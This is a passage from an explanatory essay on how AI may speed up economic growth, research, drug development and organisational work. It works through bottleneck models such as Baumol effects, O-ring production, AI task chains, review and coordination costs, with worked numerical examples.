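The "trend" is steady growth at the initial rate. The figure of 4% by 2040 that Coey contrasted with AI researchers' expectations comes from the January draft and has barely changed since. It applies only to the historical pattern. Under the computer pattern in Charles Jones's May slides, income per person in 2040 would be about three times as high as the trend.

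A simple approximation in the March draft shows why the two simulations differ so much:

feedback ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

If feedback is above 1, growth eventually explodes. The calculation uses 0.5% a year for people's improvement, which Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection, and 3% a year for growth in total output. With an automation rate of 1.7% a year, as in private business, feedback is about 0.98. With a rate of 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2.1.

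The historical pattern is thus very close to the dividing line, which lies at an automation rate of 1.75%. A σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would raise the historical pattern's value to 1.3. The more exact calculation in the draft gives 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. At 0.90 it would settle at 9%. Nobody can measure the inputs well enough to tell these cases apart, so the model is of little use for predicting the distant future on this path. The slow start is a more reliable result, because feedback this weak takes decades to build up.

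### Bottlenecks in research

Many people expect AI to affect growth most through research. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models how a laboratory, firm or whole field can make the most progress on a fixed budget. Unlike his growth paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, it leaves out the wider economy. In the model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the work back.

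His examples use a σ of 0.5, the value that corresponds to Amdahl's law. About a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they now do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. This calculation is the same as the earlier one with reallocation, except that the laboratory moves money, rather than people, to the slow tasks.

Even a 2.25-fold speedup is probably too high an estimate for AI alone, because the non-labor third includes buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI could do only half of the non-labor tasks, infinite intelligence would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

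Automating tasks that people still do has a much larger effect. The table assumes that machines now do half of all research tasks. AI then takes over part of the other half, and machines become either ten times as productive or infinitely productive at everything they do.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Progress if machines are 10 times as productive | Progress if they are infinitely productive |
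|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times as fast | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 56 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With these numbers, AI can't do that, however intelligent it is, unless it takes over slightly more than half of the tasks that people now do. Once it can do 80% of them, machines about ten times as good as today's are enough. A laboratory should usually prefer an ordinary system that can also run the experiments to a more intelligent one that is limited to the laboratory's present uses.

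The speedups are also only initial, because in many fields each advance makes the next one harder to find. Economic growth then depends on combining progress across fields, so the slowest fields may hold it back a second time. Ten times as much progress in software would not make the economy grow ten times as fast if medicine and construction advanced as before.

The evidence for a σ near 0.5 in research comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. All the estimates were below 1, with a median of about 0.5. But the study measured how the contributions of different people combine, and AI may combine with people differently. Jones also points to his own field, economics, where computers have sped up calculation enormously without speeding up progress to match. This is good evidence that faster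 calculation alone was never enough, but weaker evidence about systems that also choose the question and interpret the answer.

He thinks AI could still be important even if it didn't produce a tenfold speedup. If it raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with roughly 15 times at the old rate.

### Decades of fast growth before the limit

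The main reply from people who expect very fast growth even if AI never learns to do everything is that a limit on output matters only when the economy gets near it. The formulas for σ are enough to show this argument, but economists can also explore such growth paths in *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of how computing power, better algorithms and automation affect the economy.

Suppose people do all the work in an economy, with equal skill and pay, and σ is 0.3. Machines then become infinitely productive at most of the tasks. The table shows how far output can rise and how many years of 20% growth that would take.

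| Tasks that still need people | Highest possible output if nobody changes tasks | Highest possible output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks | Years of 20% growth to reach the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 5 |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 18 |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 23 |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 720 times | 36 |

If one task in twenty always needs a person, the economy can still grow 72-fold before it reaches the limit. At 20% a year, that would take more than two decades. Even with a σ of zero, output could rise 20-fold. Bottlenecks will probably always exist, but this does not imply that growth will be slow in this century.

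Most of the gain depends on reallocation. Without it, the same economy reaches its limit at 3.6 times its old output. Growth would also slow well before the limit, and the table assumes unlimited machines, which someone must first build and power. The table shows that a few tasks that only people can do need not prevent decades of rapid growth, but it doesn't show that such growth will happen.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations are consistent with this, since the variant in which some tasks always need people follows the same path as the others for 75 years. They disagree with the optimists mainly about how quickly machines take over tasks. By ChatGPT's estimates, people did 19% of the tasks in private business in 2023. Machines have historically taken over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and at that rate people's share would take almost 80 years to fall to 5%. At the computer industry's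 rate of 4%, it would take about 33 years. To get there by 2040, machines would have to take over about 8% a year, nearly five times the historical rate.

The blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because general-purpose robots should be able to do most human labor by around 2030. The remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy supply and would rarely involve human labor. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people will still be helping dementia patients through confused nights, rewiring renovated buildings and teaching kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires.

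The historical rate is a reasonable starting point because it already includes the effects of electricity, industrial robots and the computer. It is weaker evidence about a technology that can learn many tasks at once, and as Bayesian Investor notes, the data behind it end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents were widely used. The blogger's date for robots is a forecast based largely on AI's progress at cognitive tasks, and even after a robot can rewire a house in a demonstration, manufacturers still have to build millions of them. Both sides also assume a fixed list of tasks, an assumption that other critics dispute.

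### From growth rates to one organization

These models imply that if AI keeps making drafts cheaper and every draft still needs a person to review it, review will take a growing share of an organization's spending. Good reviewers will probably become more expensive too. A firm can plan for that by training reviewers before it needs them. In Benjamin Jones's model, which works for a single laboratory, money saved on automated tasks does the most good if it goes to the slow ones.

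However, the models leave out the time that work spends waiting. They assume that labor and machines go wherever they are most valuable, and they measure output by the year. A task is "slow" in Baumol's sense if an hour of work on it yields no more than it used to, regardless of how long anyone waits for it. A safety inspection may take an inspector two hours, as it did in 1990, and happen either the next morning or six weeks later, depending on how many inspectors there are and how they schedule their visits.

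So nobody can work out approval times from a forecast of 2.5% growth by 2075 or a labor share of two-thirds. Even if the slow simulation is right, a bank could cut its loan approvals from three weeks to a day, because one bank hardly affects national output and its faster service may mostly win customers from other banks. A ministry could also take as long as ever under the fast simulation, provided the rest of the economy doesn't have to wait for it.

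A company also can't infer σ for the economy from finding that sign-offs take 60% of its cycle time. The delay might come from a rule about who may sign, in which case letting a second manager approve could remove it. Or the manager may need those weeks to investigate each case, and a second manager would let the company handle more cases without shortening any investigation. A growth model would treat the manager's work in both situations as the same quantity of human labor, so the company has to look at how its own steps depend on one another.

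## Chains of steps inside a firm: why the last step matters most

The steps of a firm's work depend on one another for quality as well as time, because one bad step can ruin the work of all the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger despite the shuttle's excellent engines.

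In the O-ring theory, each step has a quality, such as the chance that someone does it correctly, and output depends on all the qualities multiplied together. If the firm gets each of the five steps in its product change right 95% of the time, it gets all five right 77% of the time. If AI drafts ten times as fast but gets only 70% of drafts right, that figure falls to 57%. If the firm discovers failures only at the end and has to start again, a successful change takes 129 days on average without AI (100 / 0.774) and 112 days with it (64 / 0.570). The speedup is 1.15, compared with 1.56 if AI's drafts were right as often as the old ones.

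An improvement in one step is also worth more when the other steps are good. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* extends Kremer's model to workers who each do two tasks. In that model, when one worker gets better, an improvement by any coworker becomes more valuable. If a process has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the whole process succeeds 35% of the time. Perfecting one step raises that to 39%, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the other nine steps are already perfect, perfecting the tenth adds 10 points.

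### Moving time to the tasks that remain

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker who has a fixed amount of time to divide among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

Suppose four tasks share one unit of time, and the quality of each equals the time the worker spends on it. Each task gets a quarter, so output is ¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1/256. If a machine of quality m takes over one task, the worker can spend a third of the time on each of the other three, and output is m/27. That is more than 1/256 if m exceeds 27/256, or 0.105. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

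| Tasks automated | Output | Worker's quality at the task before the machine takes it | Machine quality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m/27 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| 2 | m²/4 | 0.33 | 0.148 |
| 3 | m³ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | m⁴ | 1 | 1 |

The first machine can raise output even if it is less than half as good as the worker, because the worker's three remaining tasks each improve by a third. The last machine frees no time for other tasks, so it has to match a worker who now does one task four times as well as before. A machine with a quality of 0.3 is better at every task than the worker was at the start, but the firm produces more than three times as much if it leaves the last task to the worker than if it automates all four.

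The example keeps the main assumptions of Gans and Goldfarb's model: qualities multiply, the worker's time is fixed and machines have a given quality. It also assumes that doubling the time doubles the quality, which is optimistic. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the first machine has to be 65% as good as the worker instead of 42%. If extra time makes no difference, the machine has to be as good as the worker.

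The worker must also be free to move time between tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most economic models assume complete freedom to do this, and very few allow for partial flexibility. With no flexibility, the machine would have to beat the worker's original 0.25 at every task.

Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if machines improve smoothly. The thresholds in the table don't produce this result, because they rise from one task to the next, so a firm would automate one task at a time. But the table leaves out the price of the machines. Count output without machines as 1, and suppose that machines have a quality of 0.5 and cost 8 each:

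| Machines | Output | Output minus the cost of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.7 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 |

A firm that tried one or two machines would conclude that automation loses money, although three machines would make it eight times better off. If machine quality rose gradually from zero, this firm would buy nothing until quality reached about 0.46 and would then buy three machines at once. A pilot project that automates a single step could therefore be misleading.

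Gans and Goldfarb's third result is that workers' income can rise while automation is partial. With three machines in the example, output is 32 times as high, so doing the last task 1% better is worth 32 times as much as before. The firm has good reason to pay for someone who does that task well, though it may not have to pay much if many people can do it well. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, common measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI, which add up the risks to its separate tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

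The gains may also go to only some staff. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that keeping tasks bundled can preserve a senior job while eliminating the junior role that used to include the automated part.

### Why AI may take over a step that people do better

So far machines have taken over tasks one at a time, and the order of the tasks has not mattered. Demirer and colleagues study work with a fixed order, where every handover from AI to a person takes time because the person has to check what AI has done. The firm can avoid some of these checks by letting AI do several steps in a row, which they call a chain. A person looks only at the final result, and if it is wrong, AI tries the whole chain again:

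average time for a chain = time for one check / chance that every step succeeds

Their main example has three steps. For each step, the last column shows the average time, including repeated tries, if a person checks AI's work on that step alone.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's chance of success | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
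| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the first two should go to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three, it gets everything right about 26% of the time and needs about four tries, but each try takes only 4 units of checking, so the average total is 15.6. AI takes over the second step even though a person does it in half the time, because giving it to a person would require someone to do or check the first step as well, which would take about 25 units.

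The saving depends on how easily a person can judge the final result. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking it takes the same time however many steps AI has done, though they note that a little extra checking time per step would not change their argument. In this example a check takes 4 units, and the chain remains worthwhile as long as a check takes less than about 9. A reviewer who has to trace every figure in a report back to its source could easily need more. The model also assumes that the reviewer never misses an error and that each new try has the same chance of success as the first, but an AI system that misunderstands the task may fail in the same way every time.

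The order of steps can matter as much as their number. In another of the paper's examples, a process has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI at all and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2. Two firms with the same tasks and the same AI could therefore report quite different results.

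Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. One is a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations, which they combined with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. The database doesn't record the order of the tasks, so they used a language model to supply a plausible one. The other covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, whose order practitioners had documented.

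In both, the steps that AI performs are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. In the occupational data, AI is also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to perform a task if it performs a neighboring one, after adjusting for the kind of work. That is a substantial difference, since AI performs only 13% of all tasks in the data. But the average chain is only 1.45 tasks long, so most chains are single tasks, where, according to the theory, a person checks every result. Neighboring tasks may also resemble each other in ways that the adjustments miss.

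Demirer and colleagues tested whether scattered steps hold back automation. Their results are mixed, and all of them are correlations. In the documented business processes, AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps that suit it were more scattered. In the occupational data, they found no clear effect. An earlier version of the paper reported one there, but it adjusted for a narrower set of suitable tasks than it used to measure scattering, so part of that effect may have come from the number of suitable tasks instead of their order. The researchers think the two results differ because the business processes have a recorded order. That is plausible, but the process data also have a weakness, because the researchers had to infer what AI does in each process from similar tasks in the occupational database.

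### When the firm can redraw jobs

These tests concern what Demirer and colleagues call the short run, when jobs and wages are fixed and a firm chooses only which steps to give to AI. In the long run, the firm can also change which steps each worker does. The model assumes that a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, and that the firm pays this wage even while the worker does something simple. For example, a professor is paid the same wage while wiping the board, but bringing in a lower-paid worker in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

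The cost of a job is therefore its total skill multiplied by its total time, including time spent handing work to the next person. In the paper's example, three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing over the work takes 3 units after the first task and half a unit after the second. The cheapest arrangement is to give the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another, at a cost of 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 18.

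Now suppose AI takes over the first task and leaves only a check that takes as long as the task did but requires a skill of 1 instead of 3. In the short run the firm saves nothing, because neither pay nor time changes. In the long run the cost falls to 11 if the firm keeps the same two jobs and to 10.5 if it makes each task a separate job. Nearly all of this saving comes from paying less for a less skilled job, so the firm gains largely at its workers' expense.

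With other numbers, AI would lead the firm to merge jobs instead of splitting them, and Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction. The small gain from redrawing the jobs themselves fits Gans's finding that gradual technical change mostly shifts the content of jobs gradually, and that adjusting their boundaries saves little. Larger reorganizations happen when the number of jobs changes or when standard formats make work easier to hand over.

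### Why people keep doing tasks that AI can do

Checking is slow partly because the checker hasn't done the work. The economist Philip Trammell builds a theory on this in *Workflows and Automation*. Employers usually hire people for jobs that combine several tasks instead of paying for each task separately, and Trammell suggests this may be because doing one task makes people better at related ones.

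The Marginal Revolution blog post *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. Suppose each takes four hours a day and AI can do all the writing. If the programmer debugs AI's code as quickly as their own, AI saves four hours. If they are a quarter less productive at debugging AI's code, debugging takes 5.3 hours and AI saves 2.7. If they are half as productive, debugging takes eight hours and AI saves nothing.

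If they are less productive still, they should keep writing the code by hand, even though AI could do it instantly. Once AI can also debug, they no longer need the understanding they gained from writing the code, and AI saves all eight hours. Automating the first half of the job may therefore save no time until the second half is automated too, whereas Amdahl's law would have predicted a saving of four hours from each half.

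Trammell also thinks that if machines learn from experience, as workers do, automating two jobs can have more than twice the effect of automating one, because a machine can learn from a wider range of tasks than any one person performs.

How much this matters depends on how much slower people are when they work on something they didn't produce. Trammell cites a study by Shen and Tamkin as evidence of this slowdown. But many programmers already spend much of their time on code that colleagues wrote, so they lose less when AI writes it. They may also get better at reading AI's code, or AI may get better at explaining it. The longer reviews at companies that adopted AI coding tools are only indirect evidence for the theory, since reviewers had rarely written the code they reviewed even before AI.

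Jakub Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* argues that while a task still has steps that only people can do, people and machines are complements, and better machines make those steps more valuable. Once machines can do every step, people and machines become substitutes. In the model, workers' share of output rises under partial automation and falls under full automation.

Suppose a report sells for $100 and takes an hour of drafting and an hour of checking. An hour of work is then worth $50. If AI drafts for free and the price stays the same, a checker can finish a report every hour, so an hour is worth $100. If AI then learns to check too and produces a complete report for $5, nobody will pay more than $5 for an hour of checking. Checkers' pay would have risen until shortly before it collapsed, so rising pay for bottleneck work is poor evidence that the work is safe from automation.

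### Small gains before a ceiling or a jump

Under all these theories, AI can improve for a long time with little visible effect and then have a large one. Another example from Demirer and colleagues shows how this could happen, using the second and third steps from the three-step table, which take 6 and 8 units by hand. AI quality, measured from 0 to 1, rises over the example and determines how often AI succeeds at each step. The success rate on the easy step equals AI quality, while the rate on the hard step equals AI quality to the 11th power.

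| AI quality | AI's success on the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | almost 0 | Both by hand | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.4% | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | 9% | AI does the easy step | 11 |
| 0.9 | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both | 7.4 |
| 1 | 100% | AI does both | 4 |

Raising quality from 0 to 0.9 saves 3.6 units, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves 6.4. Just after the firm hands over both steps, at a quality of about 0.92, the time falls nearly thirty times as fast as it did just before, though it doesn't jump at any point.

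Now suppose AI's success on the hard step never rises above 31%. The firm's history up to that point is the same, but the average time can never fall below 10, however good AI becomes at the easy step. Records of time saved up to a quality of 0.9 therefore fit a permanent ceiling just as well as they fit an approaching jump. The same was true of the growth figures in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation.

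Small gains so far are thus weak evidence against large gains later, but they aren't evidence for them either. Plenty of technologies had small effects at first and never had large ones. If someone explains every disappointing result by saying that the last step hasn't been automated yet, no such result could refute their theory.

Better evidence comes from the steps that people still do. In the example, raising quality from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts total time by only 5%, but it raises AI's success rate on the hard step from 9% to 31%. The firm would see that increase only if it tested AI on work that people still do by hand. If the success rate on that work is rising, a large saving may be close, but if it has been flat for years while AI improved elsewhere, a ceiling is more likely. Trammell's theory suggests also comparing how long people take to finish work that AI began with how long they take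 to finish work they began themselves.

Even if many firms experience a jump, the economy as a whole may not, because firms will reach the point of handing over a whole chain at different times. If these dates were spread evenly over 20 years, 5% of firms would make the change each year and national output would rise fairly smoothly. Marginal Revolution's post predicts that AI's effect on growth will be much slower than the power of the models suggests, and will then come "all at once", but it gives no date.

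*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a less dramatic conclusion from a model in which data from automated tasks helps to automate others. Even where machines eventually do everything, people's share of tasks shrinks more and more slowly. On one such path, people would do 10% of tasks after 20 years, 5% after 40 and 2.5% after 80. If the last tasks in a chain are worth the most, the largest gains could take a very long time to arrive.

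A success rate is also of little use when something other than AI's ability is the obstacle. If a law required a person to do the hard step in the example, the work would still take 10 units instead of 4, even if AI could succeed at that step every time.

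## Why sign-offs, meetings and physical work stay slow

Bottleneck arguments depend on premise 3, that an organization cannot skip its slow steps, replace them or run them in parallel. Whether this is true of a particular step depends on why the step is slow. There are five common reasons:

1. A process in the world takes its time, such as a test of how long a machine lasts.
2. People have only so much attention.
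3. Someone has to answer for the result.
4. Several people have to agree.
5. A rule fixes a waiting period.

One step can be slow for several of these reasons. In the product example, the ten days of waiting for sign-off might consist of an hour of reading, six days when the manager was busy, and almost four days of argument with the sales department. An AI summary of the document would shorten only the hour of reading.

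### Physical processes

Insilico Medicine is testing rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease that usually kills within a few years. The company used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The later dates below are the company's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
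| AI identifies the protein | End of 2019 |
| Company chooses a candidate drug | 18 months later |
| Mid-stage trial with 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| Recruitment of 320 patients for the final trial | About September 2026 to November 2028 |
| Last patient finishes 52 weeks of treatment | About November 2029 |
| First results | December 2029 |
| Application to the regulator | March 2030 |
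| Approval | September 2030 |

The journal paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico Medicine took 18 months to find its drug candidate. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), this stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, so AI may have saved between one year and two and a half. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The whole path takes almost 11 years if everything goes to plan, so the overall speedup is between 1.09 and 1.23. Even if the company had found its candidate instantly, patients would still have waited more than nine years.

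Other drugs face a similar wait. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports an average of about 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval for 2011 to 2020, including 1.3 years for the regulatory process. Rentosertib reached human testing 30 months into the project, according to the company's own article *AI Meets IPF*, so its trials and approval would take about eight years.

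Biology fixes only the 52 weeks of treatment in the final trial. Recruitment takes 26 months because patients are scarce and each hospital sees only a few. AI could shorten the trial without changing how it is run, by designing a more effective drug. A drug with twice the effect would need roughly a quarter as many patients for the same statistical certainty. At the planned pace, the company could recruit those 80 patients in six and a half months, which would save about as much time as AI saved in finding the candidate. The regulator might still want more patients, to look for side effects.

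Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He writes that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work and researchers have to measure small effects. His counterexample is the COVID vaccines. Moderna made its first batch on February 7, 2020, and asked for US emergency authorization on November 30, according to *Vaccination is the most effective and best way to avoid the disease*. The vaccine was 94.1% effective, so 196 infections among some 30,000 participants were enough to show that it worked.

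Amodei thinks about two months should have been enough for approval. That is hard to reconcile with the trial that *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* describes. Participants got two injections 28 days apart, and the efficacy figure covers infections from 14 days after the second. Each person therefore spent 42 days in the trial before contributing to that figure. A two-month schedule would have left less than three weeks for everything else, so regulators would have had to accept a different kind of evidence.

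The same essay lists five things that limit what intelligence can speed up:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own rate and experiments often build on earlier ones
- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects these limits to restrain AI heavily at first, and most of them to loosen as AI finds ways around them. For example, better laboratory models might replace some animal experiments, and some countries might make trials less bureaucratic. He predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one. Some readers in a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* think he overestimates these limits. One asks how anyone could be confident that most of them can't be overcome, given far more intellectual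 labor than civilization has ever spent on any topic. Another expects humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold.

Rentosertib fits the first half of Amodei's picture, in which constraints are heavy early on. The vaccine shows that development doesn't have to take a decade, but it had advantages that few drugs have: a very large effect, enormous public demand and a disease so common that infections accumulated within weeks.

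### Attention and the novelty bottleneck

Liang's model, in which human effort grows with the amount of output, suggests why better AI may not free people from a task. It treats the task as a long list of decisions, some of them new in the sense that the AI cannot guess what the person wants. People have to divide the task into pieces, specify the new decisions, check the output and correct the errors. If each of these takes a fixed average time per decision, then

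human effort = (dividing + specifying + checking + correcting) × number of decisions

Better AI shrinks only the sum in brackets. Liang simulated tasks in which 30% of the decisions were new, leaving out the effort of dividing them up. If specifying one new decision takes a minute, Liang's settings imply these times for a task of 100 decisions:

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying 30 new decisions | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
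| Checking all 100 decisions | 5 | 2 |
| Correcting errors | 49 | 4 |
| **Total** | **84** | **36** |

With the stronger AI, the person has almost nothing to correct but still has to explain what they want. Even if the AI made no mistakes and needed no checking, the person would still have 30 minutes of work here, and five hours in a task with 1,000 decisions.

The model assumes that decisions are independent, that each is either new or routine, that checking means looking at the output, that people know from the start what they want, and that the AI learns nothing during the task. Even when automatic tests or machine-checked proofs replace human checking, people still have to specify what they want, because a program can pass its tests and still not be what they wanted.

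Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if the AI learns during the task. Suppose the AI needs help with the first decision, has a 1 in 2 chance of needing it with the second, a 1 in 3 chance with the third, and so on. The person would then specify about 5 decisions in a task with 100 decisions and 7 or 8 in a task with 1,000, instead of 30 and 300. In March 2026 Liang knew of no system that learned this way, though AI agents could already refer back to earlier answers while they worked.

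The assumption of independence also looks weak, since an instruction like "do it like last year's report" may settle a hundred decisions at once. Liang replies that short instructions often leave preferences unstated. Someone who asks for an app that turns $10,000 into $100,000 of yearly revenue might not know whether they would accept one that is legally doubtful, or that collapses after six months, until they see the proposal. This is a good argument that work that depends on taste or judgment will still need some human effort, but a weaker one that the effort must grow in strict proportion to the task.

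### Responsibility

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can delay work if nobody else is allowed to approve it. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) observes that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, and that AI has reversed this. When he wrote, the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Many changes in such a queue go out of date before anyone can merge them.

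Ronacher expects AI to review AI-written code before a person sees it, but he argues that machines cannot carry responsibility. As long as he is responsible for the software, he has to understand it, so he remains the bottleneck, as he was before AI.

A project can respond by restricting the contributions it accepts. The software project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people who aren't already trusted. The alternative is to move responsibility from the individual to the organization, as happened in the textile industry. Once factories made cloth, individual weavers no longer answered for bad cloth, and the factory replaced it. Ronacher does not know how this would work for software, and despite the title of his piece, he does not think review is the final bottleneck.

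People can answer for work without reading all of it. A chief executive signs accounts that contain millions of entries, relying on controls and auditors. Similarly, an engineering director could answer for the rule that decides which changes need a human reviewer, not for each change. The company that let software approve some pull requests has started to do this. It works best where a failure is cheap to put right, as with cloth. Where the damage is permanent, compensation is a poor substitute for prevention. If the person who signs doesn't understand the work well enough to refuse it, the signature only determines who is blamed for a failure.

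### Agreement

In 1975 Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. Part of the reason is that more pairs of people may have to coordinate. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people have 10 and ten people have 45. Managers can reduce this number by splitting the ten into two teams of five and having one person from each team coordinate with the other. That leaves 21 pairs, 10 within each team and one between them.

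If AI lets fewer people do the same work, it should cut the number of pairs further. However, each person then produces more, and colleagues have to fit that extra output together with their own. Liang puts both effects into a formula:

elapsed time = human work / people + people × (coordination + integration × AI speed)

In Liang's example, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With AI that makes each person ten times as productive, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units. The speedup is only 1.8 times because half the time goes into coordinating people and integrating their work. If the extra output needed no integrating, the fastest team would have 32 people and take 32 units. Liang chose these numbers for illustration, and the result depends heavily on how much of one person's AI-written work the others have to absorb.

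Smaller teams should need fewer meetings where people report what they have been doing. Other meetings exist because departments want different things. If sales wants an early launch and the safety department wants another test, shrinking each department from twenty people to two doesn't resolve the disagreement. AI can tell each side what the other fears, or draft a compromise overnight, but somebody still has to give way.

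The evidence so far is mostly about an early tool. Microsoft gave some workers at many firms access to Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, and compared them with workers who did not have it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that workers with Copilot spent less time on email but no less time in meetings, including recurring ones. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), notes that workers used the tool most for summarizing meetings. It suggests that AI makes meetings more useful, so people hold brainstorming sessions in the time they could have saved. Meetings probably also stay long because shortening one takes everyone's consent, whereas anyone can answer email faster alone. Agents that attend meetings or negotiate for people might have a larger effect, which this experiment could not test.

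### Fixed waiting periods

If the law requires 30 days' notice, working faster during those 30 days doesn't shorten the wait. AI can help a firm file sooner, which starts the period earlier, and avoid mistakes that would make an agency restart it. Many official periods are deadlines rather than minimum waits, so the delay may come from limited staff attention. An agency with six months to decide might decide in two if its staff could read faster.

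Legislators could quickly abolish a waiting period, unlike a delay set by biology, such as the time cells take to grow. But easing the rules may achieve less than their critics hope. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* examines 72 drugs for rare diseases that the United States approved between 2020 and 2023. Even drugs in programs that speed up the handling of promising treatments still took a median of 7.2 years from first trial to application, compared with 8.2 for the others. Some of that one-year difference may come from the drugs themselves, since regulators select promising ones for these programs.

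### When human editing makes the work worse

All of this assumes the human step is worth having. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, in which people who worked with the strongest AI models produced worse results than the models did alone.

Merali randomly gave each participant either no model or one of 13, ranging from Llama-2 to GPT-5. Tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analyzing a marketing test. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more raised the participant's pay from $15 to $30. For the analytical and writing tasks, Merali also had the graders mark what the models produced without human help.

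| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to over 6 |
| People with any model, weak or strong | About 4.3 |

People using the weaker models scored more than half a point higher than those models did alone, but people using the strongest models scored as much as 1.7 points lower than the model alone. Better models still saved time, about 8% for each year of progress.

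The flat result for quality is less certain than the averages make it look. Readers of Merali's summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, pointed out that the data points are noisy and have no error bars, and that the result may depend on two outliers. In an earlier experiment with 300 translators, Merali (2024) found that grades rose with stronger models, by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. The results may differ because translators are better at recognizing a good translation than consultants are at recognizing a good memo.

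The experiment also did not test review itself. Participants used a chat window as they liked, and nobody gave them a finished draft to approve or reject. Some may have damaged good drafts, while others may have asked poor questions or used the model for only part of the task. Merali says the cause is unknown. The pay scheme gave no reason to aim above 5, but the average was below 5, so many participants missed a bonus that the strongest models would probably have earned them.

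In the newsletter article *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, Fuqua (2026), a specialist in corporate automation, finds the result unsurprising because reviewers in large organizations often make work look familiar by softening direct judgments and removing unusual structure. Fuqua adds that review can reduce risk even when it doesn't improve the product.

An average grade would not show the benefit of catching rare, expensive errors. Suppose one AI report in 50 contains an error that would cost $100,000, and a reviewer catches half of these errors. Review then prevents an average loss of $1,000 per report. If the reviewer's time costs $300 and the reviewer's edits make a typical report worth $900 less, the firm loses $200 on each report reviewed. If the reviewer may reject a report but not rewrite it, the firm gains $700 per report. So a firm can keep the check and drop the editing, as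 long as its reviewers don't reject too many good reports.

### What a delay is worth

A pause can also be useful even if nobody works during it, because someone may notice an error, a person affected may object, or news may arrive that changes the decision. Faster thinking can't replace an objection from someone who hasn't yet heard of the plan.

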